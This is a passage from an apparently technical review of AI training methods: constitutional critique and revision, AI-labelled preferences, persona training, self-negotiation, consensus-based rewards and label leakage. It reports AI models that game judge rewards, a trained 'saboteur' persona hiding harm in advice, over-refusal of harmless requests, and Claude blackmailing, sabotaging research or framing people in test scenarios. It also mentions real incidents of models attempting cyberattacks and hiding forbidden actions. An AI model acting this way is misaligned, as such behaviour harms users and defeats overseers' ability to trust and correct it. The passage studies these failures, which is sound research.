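The first revision made nearly all the useful changes. The third critique was a request for something the reply already contained, and after the fourth, which was about young children, the model removed that same content. Bai and colleagues also found in other cases that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

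The training data pair each of the 182,831 prompts with each of its four revised replies, making about 731,000 examples. A model with no earlier feedback training learns to imitate these replies, along with the helpful model's replies to ordinary prompts. The examples leave out the drafts, critiques and principles, so the model learns to write the revised kind of reply straight away.

This chain is a tree with only one branch at each step. If the program instead samples three critiques of the same draft and two revisions from each critique, it produces six revisions. A judge can score these, and the best and worst form a preference pair. The pair suits DPO because both revisions answer the same prompt, even if they came from different critiques. The average score of a critique's two revisions also gives the critique a value, much as Motwani and colleagues valued their critiques. Some methods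 reward critics for the improvement they produce in other copies of the model.

Even the single chain has five versions of the reply, which make ten possible pairs. But labelling the later version as better would be a mistake in the grocery example, where the fourth revision hardly improves on the first. Bai and colleagues generated new replies for the comparisons instead of using such pairs.

### Comparisons labelled by a model

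In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads them with a randomly chosen principle and answers a multiple-choice question. One principle asks for the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The program doesn't just record the choice. It uses the probabilities the feedback model gives to the two options:

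target = p(A) / ( p(A) + p(B) )

If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the target is 0.75. A reward model trains on these targets and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues also let the feedback model reason before it chose. This made it better at picking the right reply, but its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning usually made clear which reply it would choose. They therefore limited the targets to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target t corresponds to a reward difference of log(t / (1 − t)), so lowering a target from 0.98 to 0.6 keeps the same reply preferred but cuts the reward difference from 3.9 to 0.4. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme replies.

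Crowdworkers then chatted with the finished models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, and chose between their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on AI labels less harmful than those trained on human labels.

This comparison favoured the new method because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained a refusal over evasive ones, while the human labels came from an earlier project whose workers had probably rewarded evasion. The result shows the benefit of changing the goal by editing a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected for the same purpose.

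In Bai and colleagues' experiments, harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The scores came from reward models trained on human comparisons. These reward models are less reliable at high scores, so the later gains are doubtful. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision lowered the harmlessness scores of small models but made almost no difference to large ones. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Using more principles didn't improve harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected it to make the replies more varied but didn't measure this.

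Training for too long made the models preachy. They scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### A model in conversation with itself

Bai and colleagues expected that the same approach could also give a model a particular personality. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tried this with three small open models and 11 personas, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a saboteur that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice. Each persona's constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as a claim to be comfortable joking about its own imperfections.

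A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, while the small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's replies over its own. As in SPIN, replies are labeled preferred or rejected based only on their source.

The small model then trains on its own writing by plain imitation. It writes 10,000 reflections on its character, for example as an encyclopedia biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both speakers with the same persona. No judge scores the conversations and none of them branch, so this self-play can only strengthen or elaborate a character the model already has, whether good or bad.

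Maiya and colleagues tested whether the character lasts by having the original model write a first reply in its usual voice and then asking a trained model to continue. A classifier guessed the persona from the continuation. Its score for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 after the DPO stage alone and 0.95 after both stages. The scores for the other two models rose from 0.66 to 0.86 and from 0.84 to 0.95.

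The second stage clearly helped, but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the conversations. Maiya and colleagues found the conversations far more varied than the reflections and think this variety made the trained models write better, but they didn't train on each kind of text separately. GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote the winning replies, also judged some of the other tests, so those results would be biased if judges score related models higher.

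Maiya and colleagues report little change in general ability, except with the saboteur persona. But in their own results, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, dropped from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing.

### Negotiating with a frozen copy

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) also makes a model talk to itself, but gives the two copies opposing aims and scores the outcome. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas, such as who should get a hospital's last ventilator, and 25 pairs of conflicting personas, such as one that minimizes cost and one that maximizes quality. Qwen3-14B, the model being trained, plays one persona, and a frozen copy of its current version plays the other.

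The copies have up to seven rounds to agree on a concrete plan. GPT-4o-mini checks for agreement after each round. If they agree, the policy writes up the plan and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they haven't agreed by the last round, the reward is 0.

The scoring follows a principle called Collective Agency, which has four parts: knowledge, benevolence, power (the ability to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the ability to adapt and grow). Power is an odd thing to reward in an AI system. The principle is also much vaguer than a rule against helping with theft, so the score depends heavily on how GPT-4o-mini applies it.

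For each dilemma and pair of personas, the program runs eight negotiations and compares their rewards using GRPO. The negotiations form a small tree that splits at the first turn. The update changes the probability of the negotiation turns but not of the final write-up, which Anantaprayoon and colleagues consider an easier task.

Giving failed negotiations a reward of 0 makes early training put a lot of weight on reaching any agreement and less on reaching a good one. Suppose four negotiations in a group of eight score 4 and the other four score 5. Their advantages are −1 and +1, a gap of 2. If one of the negotiations that scored 4 fails instead, its advantage is −2.53, and the gap between a 4 and a 5 shrinks to 0.63. Before training, about 91% of negotiations ended in agreement, so roughly half of all groups of eight would contain at least one failure.

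Agreement rose to about 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, then compared the models' final answers. The table shows how often the first model in each row won. The "solo" model was trained on the same principle without a negotiating partner.

| Comparison | Resolving the conflict | Collective Agency, dilemmas | Collective Agency, open questions |
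|---|---|---|---|
| Solo against original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |
| Negotiator against original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Negotiator against solo | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

On Collective Agency, the solo model clearly beat the negotiator on open questions but not on dilemmas. The solo model had trained on open questions and the negotiator on dilemmas, so the negotiator's advantage in resolving conflicts may come from the dilemmas rather than from negotiating. Training a solo model on the same 1,100 dilemmas would settle this. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of negotiation, that they had no human judges, and that faster agreement may just be premature compromise.

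In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The negotiator's answer encourages the client to come forward, with the claim that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", although the client could refuse. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, even though it criticized the original model's answer for overpromising exoneration.

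### Principles in a current model

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection AI uses written principles in Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters. The principles are ranked in three tiers. Safety and Beam's identity as an AI assistant always come first, accuracy and following instructions come second, and helpfulness comes third, as a default that instructions can change. Bai and colleagues drew their principles at random and did not rank them.

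The safety training still resembles the 2022 method. A model reads the safety policy and writes several candidate answers with reasoning. A judge removes answers that help with harm or refuse harmless requests, and a second model rewrites the rest so that the reasoning doesn't recite the policy. Beam then trains on the results without seeing the policy.

For helpfulness, a judge model compares the policy's reply with a fixed reply from another model on nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone. It gives one of five verdicts, which become rewards from 0 to 1. In the first version, quality peaked early and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the judge. Reflection AI switched to a stronger judge and better comparison replies, and added a length penalty because the judge favored long answers.

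It also collected new human ratings every two weeks on the latest model's replies. These mattered because raters cared most about coverage when the replies were weak and more about focus as the replies improved. A judge calibrated only at the start would have kept giving coverage too much weight.

Another problem came from a different part of the training, where some tasks required the model to ask a simulated customer for missing information. The model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary chats too. Reflection AI added two graders to penalize this and other common ways of gaming the preference reward. One penalizes unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-praise. The other penalizes responses that withhold content, such as those that ask for clarification instead of answering or refuse without good reason.

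reward = preference score × factor for unnecessary content × factor for withheld content

For example, a reply with a preference score of 0.75 and factors of 0.8 and 1 would get a final score of 0.6. The more often a grader's warnings matched human labels, the more weight they got. The two graders cover opposite faults, which makes it harder for the policy to avoid a penalty by switching from one fault to the other. Unnecessary questions became less common.

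The finished model's scores on Reflection AI's automated comparisons predicted that people would prefer it to another open model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge still agreed with people after training, at least on average and for this kind of conversation. Kenton and colleagues found that a judge comparing two mathematics solutions was especially easy to hack, so the regular human ratings probably helped here.

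Some of the principles don't require a judge to assess quality. Reflection AI first used a five-level reward to train Beam to express appropriate confidence, but the policy exploited the way the judge inferred confidence from wording. The replacement reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%, a threshold the developer sets directly.

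Reflection AI also worked out how quickly reinforcement learning spreads a habit such as heavy formatting:

change in log-odds per step ≈ 2k · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of replies with the habit, and the log-odds are log( π / (1 − π) ). The advantage g is how much more reward those replies get, measured in standard deviations, and k is a constant that sets the speed of learning. With the same advantage, a habit's share changes about 13 times as fast when it appears in half of replies as when it appears in 2%. A related equation, fitted on one run, predicted the reward gains of 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. So a developer can catch some of a judge's bad preferences before the main run by checking which habits are already common and whether the judge rewards them.

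Safety and helpfulness still conflict. In one set of tests, reinforcement learning made the model refuse 8.3% more harmful requests in relative terms but answer 10.5% fewer harmless ones. A later stage, in which Beam learned from both this model and one trained on technical tasks, partly reversed both changes. The final model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

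### Does the training carry over?

All of these methods depend on generalization, since no developer can write a critique for every situation a model will face. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested generalization by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data. They then measured how often it misbehaved in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

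| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics in the replies | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

About ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly identical scenarios helped surprisingly little. Replies that also explained why the behaviour was right helped much more. Examples of the model advising a user who faces a dilemma did better still with a tenth as much text, even though the model doesn't face the dilemma itself.

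The final rewrite descends directly from Constitutional AI. Claude reads a draft conversation together with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrites the reply to fit it better. Large models could do without the critique in the 2022 work, but the revision was essential here. Without it, the advice was hardly better than with no training.

The advice data also gave the best overall result in a broader automated audit, while training on scenarios similar to the test did little to improve behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without them. Training on scenarios similar to a test can therefore improve a model's results on it without making the model much safer.

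Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in another the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had learned facts about a character without fully adopting it.

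Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions serious misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

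The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training data generalize much better than others, and their least successful data fit Lindsey's description exactly. Their tests were simulations with a limited range of temptations, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey's statement is a general judgment and not a measured rate, but it comes seven months later and draws on experience with newer models in real use. It is a good reason not to assume that the drop to 1% would hold there.

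*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems, and real incidents often involve ones they hadn't anticipated.

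### What the principles leave to the reader

Written principles clearly have some effect of their own, since the same procedure produced a loving assistant from one constitution and a saboteur from another. Ranking safety above helpfulness also establishes which takes priority when they conflict, although a model still has to decide whether a given request is dangerous.

That decision depends on how the model reads the principles. In the grocery example, the model called one reply perfect, then faulted a nearly identical one for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although it did. Bai and colleagues describe their reward model as learning a language model's interpretations of the principles rather than the principles themselves. They found that adding principles didn't improve harmlessness scores, which suggests that the model relied heavily on its general idea of harm. This is a weak test,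 though, because many of the 16 principles were very similar.

Good principles can also fail when the model applying them judges poorly. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with Anthropic's usual reward model, and this worked even worse than simply keeping examples of good behaviour. They think the reward model couldn't identify good behaviour in those scenarios.

Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 character traits by how readily each of their three models adopted them. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving constitution, which seems to favour the principles. But GLM 4.5 Air wrote the winning replies for all three, so the models may have converged on its interpretation of the constitution.

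To separate the influence of the principles from that of the model applying them, researchers could have several unrelated models label the same pairs of replies under several constitutions. If the labels change mainly with the constitution, the principles mainly determine the labels. If they change mainly with the model, rewriting the principles won't fix a bad label, and the developer needs a different model or human labels for those cases.

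## Rewards from agreement among copies of a model

Several copies of a model answer a question, and the program treats the answer most of them reach as correct. This consensus label requires no human annotator or separate judge. It is right more often than a single copy's answer if the copies make different mistakes, but not if they make the same ones.

The simplest version takes a vote among answers that the copies wrote independently. Newer methods let the copies read one another's solutions and revise their own before the vote. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although no copy plays an opponent and no judge picks a winner.

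### From a vote to preferred and rejected solutions

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Three copies of a model solve a problem separately. Each copy then reads the other two solutions and writes a new one. Solutions that reach the majority final answer go into a preferred set, and the rest go into a rejected set.

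In one problem, a couple must check in two hours before an 8 pm flight, and the trip to the airport takes an hour. The right answer for the latest time they can leave home is 5 pm.

| Copy | First answer | Answer after reading the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 pm | 9 pm |
| 2 | 9 pm | 9 pm |
| 3 | 5 pm | 5 pm |

Copy 3 pointed out that the others were adding the travel time instead of subtracting it, but it lost the vote two to one. No answer had a majority before the discussion. Both 9 pm solutions would go into the preferred set, so this example would push the model away from the right answer. The discussion helped in other cases. When asked for the price of $130 of clothes after a 20% discount, the copies first answered $156, $104 and $74, then all settled on the correct answer, $104.

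Samanta and colleagues tried four ways of training on the two sets. Plain imitation copies the preferred solutions and ignores the rejected ones. GRPO keeps only the majority answer, has the policy write new solutions, and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. DPO pairs every preferred solution with every rejected solution to the same problem. The fourth method, KTO, needs no pairs, because every solution has its own loss:

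preferred: −log σ( β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )

rejected: −log σ( −β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )

Extra weights make up for the larger number of preferred solutions.

DPO can't use the discount problem because the copies agreed, which leaves the rejected set empty. It learns only from problems on which the copies disagree, and the majority is probably least reliable on those. The two solutions in a pair are also only approximate siblings, because each copy reads the other two solutions but not its own, so their prompts differ slightly.

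In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0% of majority solutions were right, compared with 28.1% of minority solutions, so the vote is informative but rejects some correct solutions. Ranking solutions by the model's confidence worked less well, with 51.5% of high-confidence solutions right, against 33.2% of low-confidence ones. Weak models also often fail to produce a majority. On 45.6% of school mathematics problems from GSM8K, no two of Qwen-2B's final answers matched, and the program broke the tie at random.

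### Which training method did best

Samanta and colleagues trained four small models on 1,500 problems per dataset and tested them on 500 others. The table gives the percentage of problems that a single copy solved without discussion.

| Model and test | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 27.9 | 25.9 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
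| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |

DPO or KTO came first in seven of the eight rows. Imitation barely helped, and it lowered Llama-8B's GSM8K score by almost 16 points. A likely reason is that imitation never shows the model what to avoid. During training with the other methods, the probability of rejected solutions fell sharply, while the probability of preferred solutions stayed level or rose slightly.

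The majority vote of three Llama-8B copies also became more accurate after DPO, rising from 32.8% to 59.7% on MATH problems. Repeating the cycle of discussion and training typically added another one to three percentage points.

### Does the discussion help?

To find out, Samanta and colleagues trained the same models on a vote over the copies' first answers, once with GRPO and once with DPO. These versions closely follow the earlier methods TTRL and ScPO.

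| Model and test | Untrained | First-answer vote, GRPO | First-answer vote, DPO | MACA with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 9.4 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 40.2 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 39.8 | 45.9 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 36.0 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 72.8 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 76.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
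| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

Most of the untrained scores are higher in this table than in the previous one, by 13 points for Llama-8B on MATH, so scores can't safely be compared across tables. The fairest comparison is between the two DPO columns, because they use the same loss. MACA scored higher in all eight rows, by about 7.5 points on average. GRPO on the first answers matched MACA for Qwen-2B, but it left both Llama models much worse at GSM8K than before training.

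MACA differs from the DPO baseline in two ways: the vote comes after the discussion, and the training prompts include the other copies' solutions. In a separate test, removing those solutions from the prompts made no consistent difference to a copy working alone, so most of the gain for single copies probably comes from better labels. Including the solutions mattered more when the copies worked as a group.

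### Better reasoning or shorter answers

A large caveat to these results is that every reply was limited to 256 tokens. Before training, 83% of Qwen-2B's replies to MATH problems were cut off at that limit. A cut-off reply has no final answer, so it can't match the majority answer and ends up in the rejected set. The model therefore learns to be brief, even when the majority answer is wrong.

Some of the gains shrink or disappear when the limit rises from 256 to 512 tokens. Llama-3B, trained on three mathematics datasets together, gained 21.2 points on MATH at 256 tokens but only 6.4 at 512. On GSM8K, its gain of 10.8 points became a loss of 0.2. Samanta and colleagues attribute 98% of that GSM8K gain to better reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the gain disappearing when both the original and trained models could write longer answers. Qwen-2B held up much better, gaining 15.6 points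 on MATH and 24.6 on GSM8K at 512 tokens. The method seems to improve reasoning in some models, but the scores at 256 tokens exaggerate the effect for others.

The reported gain of 16.3 points on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, should be read with similar care. Qwen-2B rose from about 0.5% to 16.7%, and both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Much of what the model learned was to give a readable answer.

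Samanta and colleagues also replaced the votes with the correct answers and got similar results. With DPO, Llama-8B reached 46.4% on MATH from votes and 45.1% from correct answers. They conclude that consensus can substitute for correct answers. Another possibility is that much of the gain came from things a model can learn from either kind of label, such as finishing on time. Some of the runs with correct answers also scored very poorly. With KTO, Llama-3B fell to 12.5% on MATH, less than half its untrained score, so these runs are not a reliable upper limit.

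### Rewarding critiques that help

MACA needs final answers that a program can match. Two good essays are never identical, so on open-ended tasks the copies have to compare replies instead of counting them. Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, propose a method for this, which they call CoNL. Four copies of a model take different personas, such as a skeptic or a formalist, to keep their solutions varied. The conversation has four stages:

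1. Each copy proposes a solution.
2. Each copy reads all the solutions, compares them in pairs without seeing the other copies' rankings, and writes critiques.
3. Each copy revises its solution or defends it against the critiques.
4. Each copy compares the revised solutions in pairs.

The comparisons often conflict, so the program combines them with the Bradley-Terry model, the one behind DPO. Each solution's score V, between 0 and 1, takes the place of the hidden reward:

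P(a beats b) = σ( V(a) − V(b) )

The program chooses the scores that make the observed votes as likely as possible. It fits one set of scores to the rankings from before the revisions and another to the rankings from after them. Each copy then earns three rewards:

solution reward = final score of its own solution

critique reward = sum over the solutions it criticised of max(0, final score − initial score)

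ranking reward = share of its final comparisons that agree with the majority

total = 1 × solution reward + 2 × critique reward + 1 × ranking reward

The program applies each reward to the text that earned it. It gives no reward for the initial rankings, because a copy could otherwise underrate a solution at the start and be rewarded when the solution's score recovered.

For example, suppose three copies, A, B and C, always rank their own solution first. Initially, A's ranking is A, B, C; B's is B, A, C; and C's is C, A, B. Solution A wins both of its pairings by two votes to one, and B beats C by the same margin. With the average score set at 0.5, the fitted scores are 0.97 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.03 for C. To keep the example small, A criticises only B, and C criticises only A. B then finds an error in C's solution, and C fixes it.

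A's final ranking is A, C, B; B's is B, C, A; and C's is C, A, B. Solution C now beats both others by two votes to one, and A beats B.

| Copy | Initial score | Final score | Solution reward | Critique reward | Ranking reward | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 2.24 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.97 |

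B has the worst solution in the end but earns the most, because its critique helped C. This is how the method is supposed to work. But B's own score fell from 0.50 to 0.03, which could happen even if its solution didn't change, because the scores only measure how the solutions compare. If all three solutions improved equally, no critic would earn anything. A critic could also earn a reward because the other solutions got worse.

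The critique reward doesn't identify which critique helped, either. If A had also criticised C's solution with a useless remark, A would have earned the same 0.94. Sui and Hooi argue that bad critiques earn little because whoever wrote a correct solution can rebut them. Rebuttals protect correct solutions, but they don't separate a useful critic from a useless one when both criticise the same flawed solution.

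### What CoNL's tests measured

Sui and Hooi compared CoNL with a self-rewarding baseline that uses the same four-stage conversation but rewards each copy for matching the majority answer. For Qwen3-8B, CoNL scored higher on all six test sets, with gains ranging from 2.7 points on USACO (competitive programming) to 8.3 points on DeepMath (difficult mathematics). For the three other models, the gains were mostly between 1.8 and 4.9 points, and CoNL scored slightly lower in two of 18 comparisons.

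Despite the method's name, all these tests had known answers. The others were two years of AIME (a high-school mathematics competition) and two sets of expert-level science problems, GPQA and FrontierScience. The results therefore don't show that CoNL works for creative writing or ethical questions, where a group could reward a persuasive style and no one could check. Sui and Hooi also drew the training problems, without their answers, from the same benchmarks. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the model probably trained on the questions it was later tested on.

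Critiques can be checked on problems with known answers. On DeepMath, the conversation corrected 82.4% of wrong solutions and made 3.1% of right ones wrong. On AIME 2025, it corrected 41.2% and made 9.4% wrong. If 60 of 100 AIME solutions start out right, these rates give about 16 corrections and 6 new errors.

The critique reward seems to contribute to the gains. Without it, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 87.1% to 83.5%, and the correlation between the group's scores and correctness fell from 0.78 to 0.55, so the copies were worse at both writing and recognising good solutions.

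### Consensus as a reward over a longer run

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, use the consensus answer directly as a reward for GRPO:

reward = 2 × (1 if the answer matches the consensus, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × format score + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

This reward doesn't use the correct answer. Before collecting the consensus answers, Srivastava and colleagues changed the discussion prompt because copies often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that another copy stated confidently. The new prompt tells each copy to look for errors in every solution, including its own, and to explain why it is keeping or changing its answer. On GSM-Plus, a harder variation of GSM8K, this reduced the rate of these switches from 28% to 13%.

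After training, six models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters gained an average of 8.92 points on GSM-Plus. A trained model answering alone beat a discussion among three untrained agents by 2.4 points on average, so training provided much of the benefit of discussion with only the compute needed for a single answer. A second cycle improved results little and sometimes made them worse.

The average gain depends heavily on the training settings. Srivastava and colleagues tried three training lengths and two sampling temperatures, and for most models the reported score is the best of the six combinations. Averaged over all six, the gain on GSM-Plus is only about 4.9 points. A developer without correct answers would have trouble picking the best setting, so the larger reported gain partly reflects knowledge of those answers, which the reward doesn't use.

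Performance collapsed in some settings. At the lower temperature, Llama-8B scored 86.81% on GSM8K after 2,000 steps, 84.91% after 5,000 and 0.15% after 10,000. Srivastava and colleagues link performance losses in small models to drift away from the starting policy and recommend a lower temperature for later cycles, but this collapse occurred in a larger model at the lower temperature.

The reward formula may be part of the problem. When all the sampled answers to a question match the consensus, their rewards differ only because of format and length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even small differences in length can produce large advantages. As the model gets better at reaching the consensus, more of its training could go into shortening answers. Srivastava and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

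They also found that GRPO did better than DPO, the opposite of MACA's main result. On GSM-Plus, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 74.71% with GRPO and 69.88% with DPO. The two projects used different models, prompts and length limits, and MACA's GRPO reward had no separate terms for format or length. GRPO can also be fragile. Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached 55.92% after 10,000 steps at the lower temperature but 19.00% at the higher one. Neither project's results establish which method makes better use of a consensus label.

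### When training does see the answer

*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version was called ACC-Debate) also trains models to discuss problems, but it scores each turn using the correct answer. One model, the actor, answers a question, and another, the critic, gives feedback. They continue for five rounds, and only the actor's last answer counts.

The value of a turn is the probability that the discussion will end at the correct answer once that turn has been taken. To estimate it, the program simulates one more round several times and calculates how often the actor is right. This resembles CoNL's critique reward, except that a turn has to move the discussion toward the correct answer, not just toward a solution the group prefers.

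Good turns can be rare if the model is weak, so the program creates some. Besides the model's natural reply, it generates two more by giving the model an answer to support, correct in one case and wrong in the other. Suppose the discussion succeeds 40% of the time after the natural reply, 80% after the reply supporting the correct answer and 30% after the reply supporting the wrong one. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, the program pairs the natural reply with the one supporting the correct answer and marks the latter as better. The natural reply is only 10 points better than the one supporting the wrong answer, so the program doesn't pair them. DPO then trains the actor and the critic separately, each on its own pairs.

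The four methods therefore differ in what their training signal is based on:

| Method | What determines the label or reward | Correct answers used in the signal | What it needs from a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACA | Majority of the final answers | No | Answers a program can match |
| Debate, Train, Evolve | Consensus answer | No | Answers a program can match |
| CoNL | The copies' rankings of one another's solutions | No | Solutions the copies can compare |
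| ACC-Collab | Chance of ending at the correct answer | Yes | A known correct answer |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, ACC-Collab raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 88.7%, compared with 81.2% for a discussion between untrained copies. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral-7B improved from 57.0% to 61.0%, and to 67.2% after a second cycle of training. Gemma-2-2B dropped from 58.0% to 51.0% on the same exam, even though the training signal was based on correct answers, and the second cycle recovered only part of the loss.

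The clearest change was in the critic. Untrained critics tended to praise wrong answers and add a detail or two. On one psychology question, the actor wrongly chose "psychological reactance", and the untrained critic called this correct. The trained critic argued for the right option, "illusory correlation", and explained how the two differ. Training on a majority vote can't produce this kind of disagreement on questions where most copies are wrong.

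Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on questions with clear right and wrong answers. The guided replies also come from a model that has the target answer in its prompt, while the policy must learn to produce similar replies without it.

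## How the label leaks into the conversation

A label is useful for training only if it depends on the merit of the reply. Label leakage means that information about the label, or about the judge that issues it, gets into the data by a route other than the reply's merit. The term has no settled use here. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish data leakage, where training and test questions overlap, from preference leakage, where a judge favours models trained on text from models related to the judge. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) treats a judge's preference for its own model family as a bias of the judge, and leakage as a flaw in the set-up, where the same signal is used to train a model and then to evaluate it.

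In a conversation tree, the label can leak in at least five ways. A simulated participant may reveal the answer, a role or speaking order may predict the verdict, or the judge may be related to the model that wrote the data. Sibling branches may also appear in both the training and test sets, and the model that labels the branches may also grade the result.

### A participant who knows the answer

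A model that is given the answer in advance, like the one that generates ACC-Collab's guided replies, can state it with a confidence that nothing in the conversation justifies. A policy trained on such replies may learn to sound confident without justification.

Simulated patients carry a similar risk if their script names the diagnosis. A real patient who doesn't yet know they have lupus can describe only joint pain and a rash, but a simulated one may mention lupus. Questions that draw out this slip score well, so the doctor model learns to ask only "What do you think is wrong?" Its accuracy rises in simulation but drops again with patients who don't know their diagnosis.

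To check for leaks, a developer first asks the diagnosing model to name the disease without any transcript, which measures how often it guesses correctly. The developer then shows it only the patient's answer to a generic question such as "How are you today?" If accuracy jumps, the answer is revealing the diagnosis. A patient script that lists symptoms without naming the disease is less likely to reveal it, but still can if the writer left out the irrelevant complaints that real patients have.

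The same test works for debate. If Arnesen and colleagues hid the debate from their judge, the judge would have only a question and two answers, and its accuracy should be near 50%. Any higher accuracy would have to come from the wording of the answers or from the judge's prior exposure to the story.

### Roles that predict the verdict

If the first debater always defends the correct answer, a judge trained on the transcripts can be right every time by choosing the first speaker. Its reported accuracy would be perfect until someone changed the speaking order. The debaters would learn nothing about arguing well from this judge, because nothing they say would affect its verdict.

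Arnesen and colleagues randomised the order in which the judge saw the debaters. To measure win rates, they also had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, once on each side. A debater won only if the judge's average confidence in it across both debates was above 50%, so getting the easier side wasn't enough.

A role can decide the verdict even when there is only one speaker. Before fine-tuning, Arnesen and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the right answer in only half the cases, so the judge must have been wrong at least 22% of the time. A policy trained against this judge would earn much of its reward just for being the consultant.

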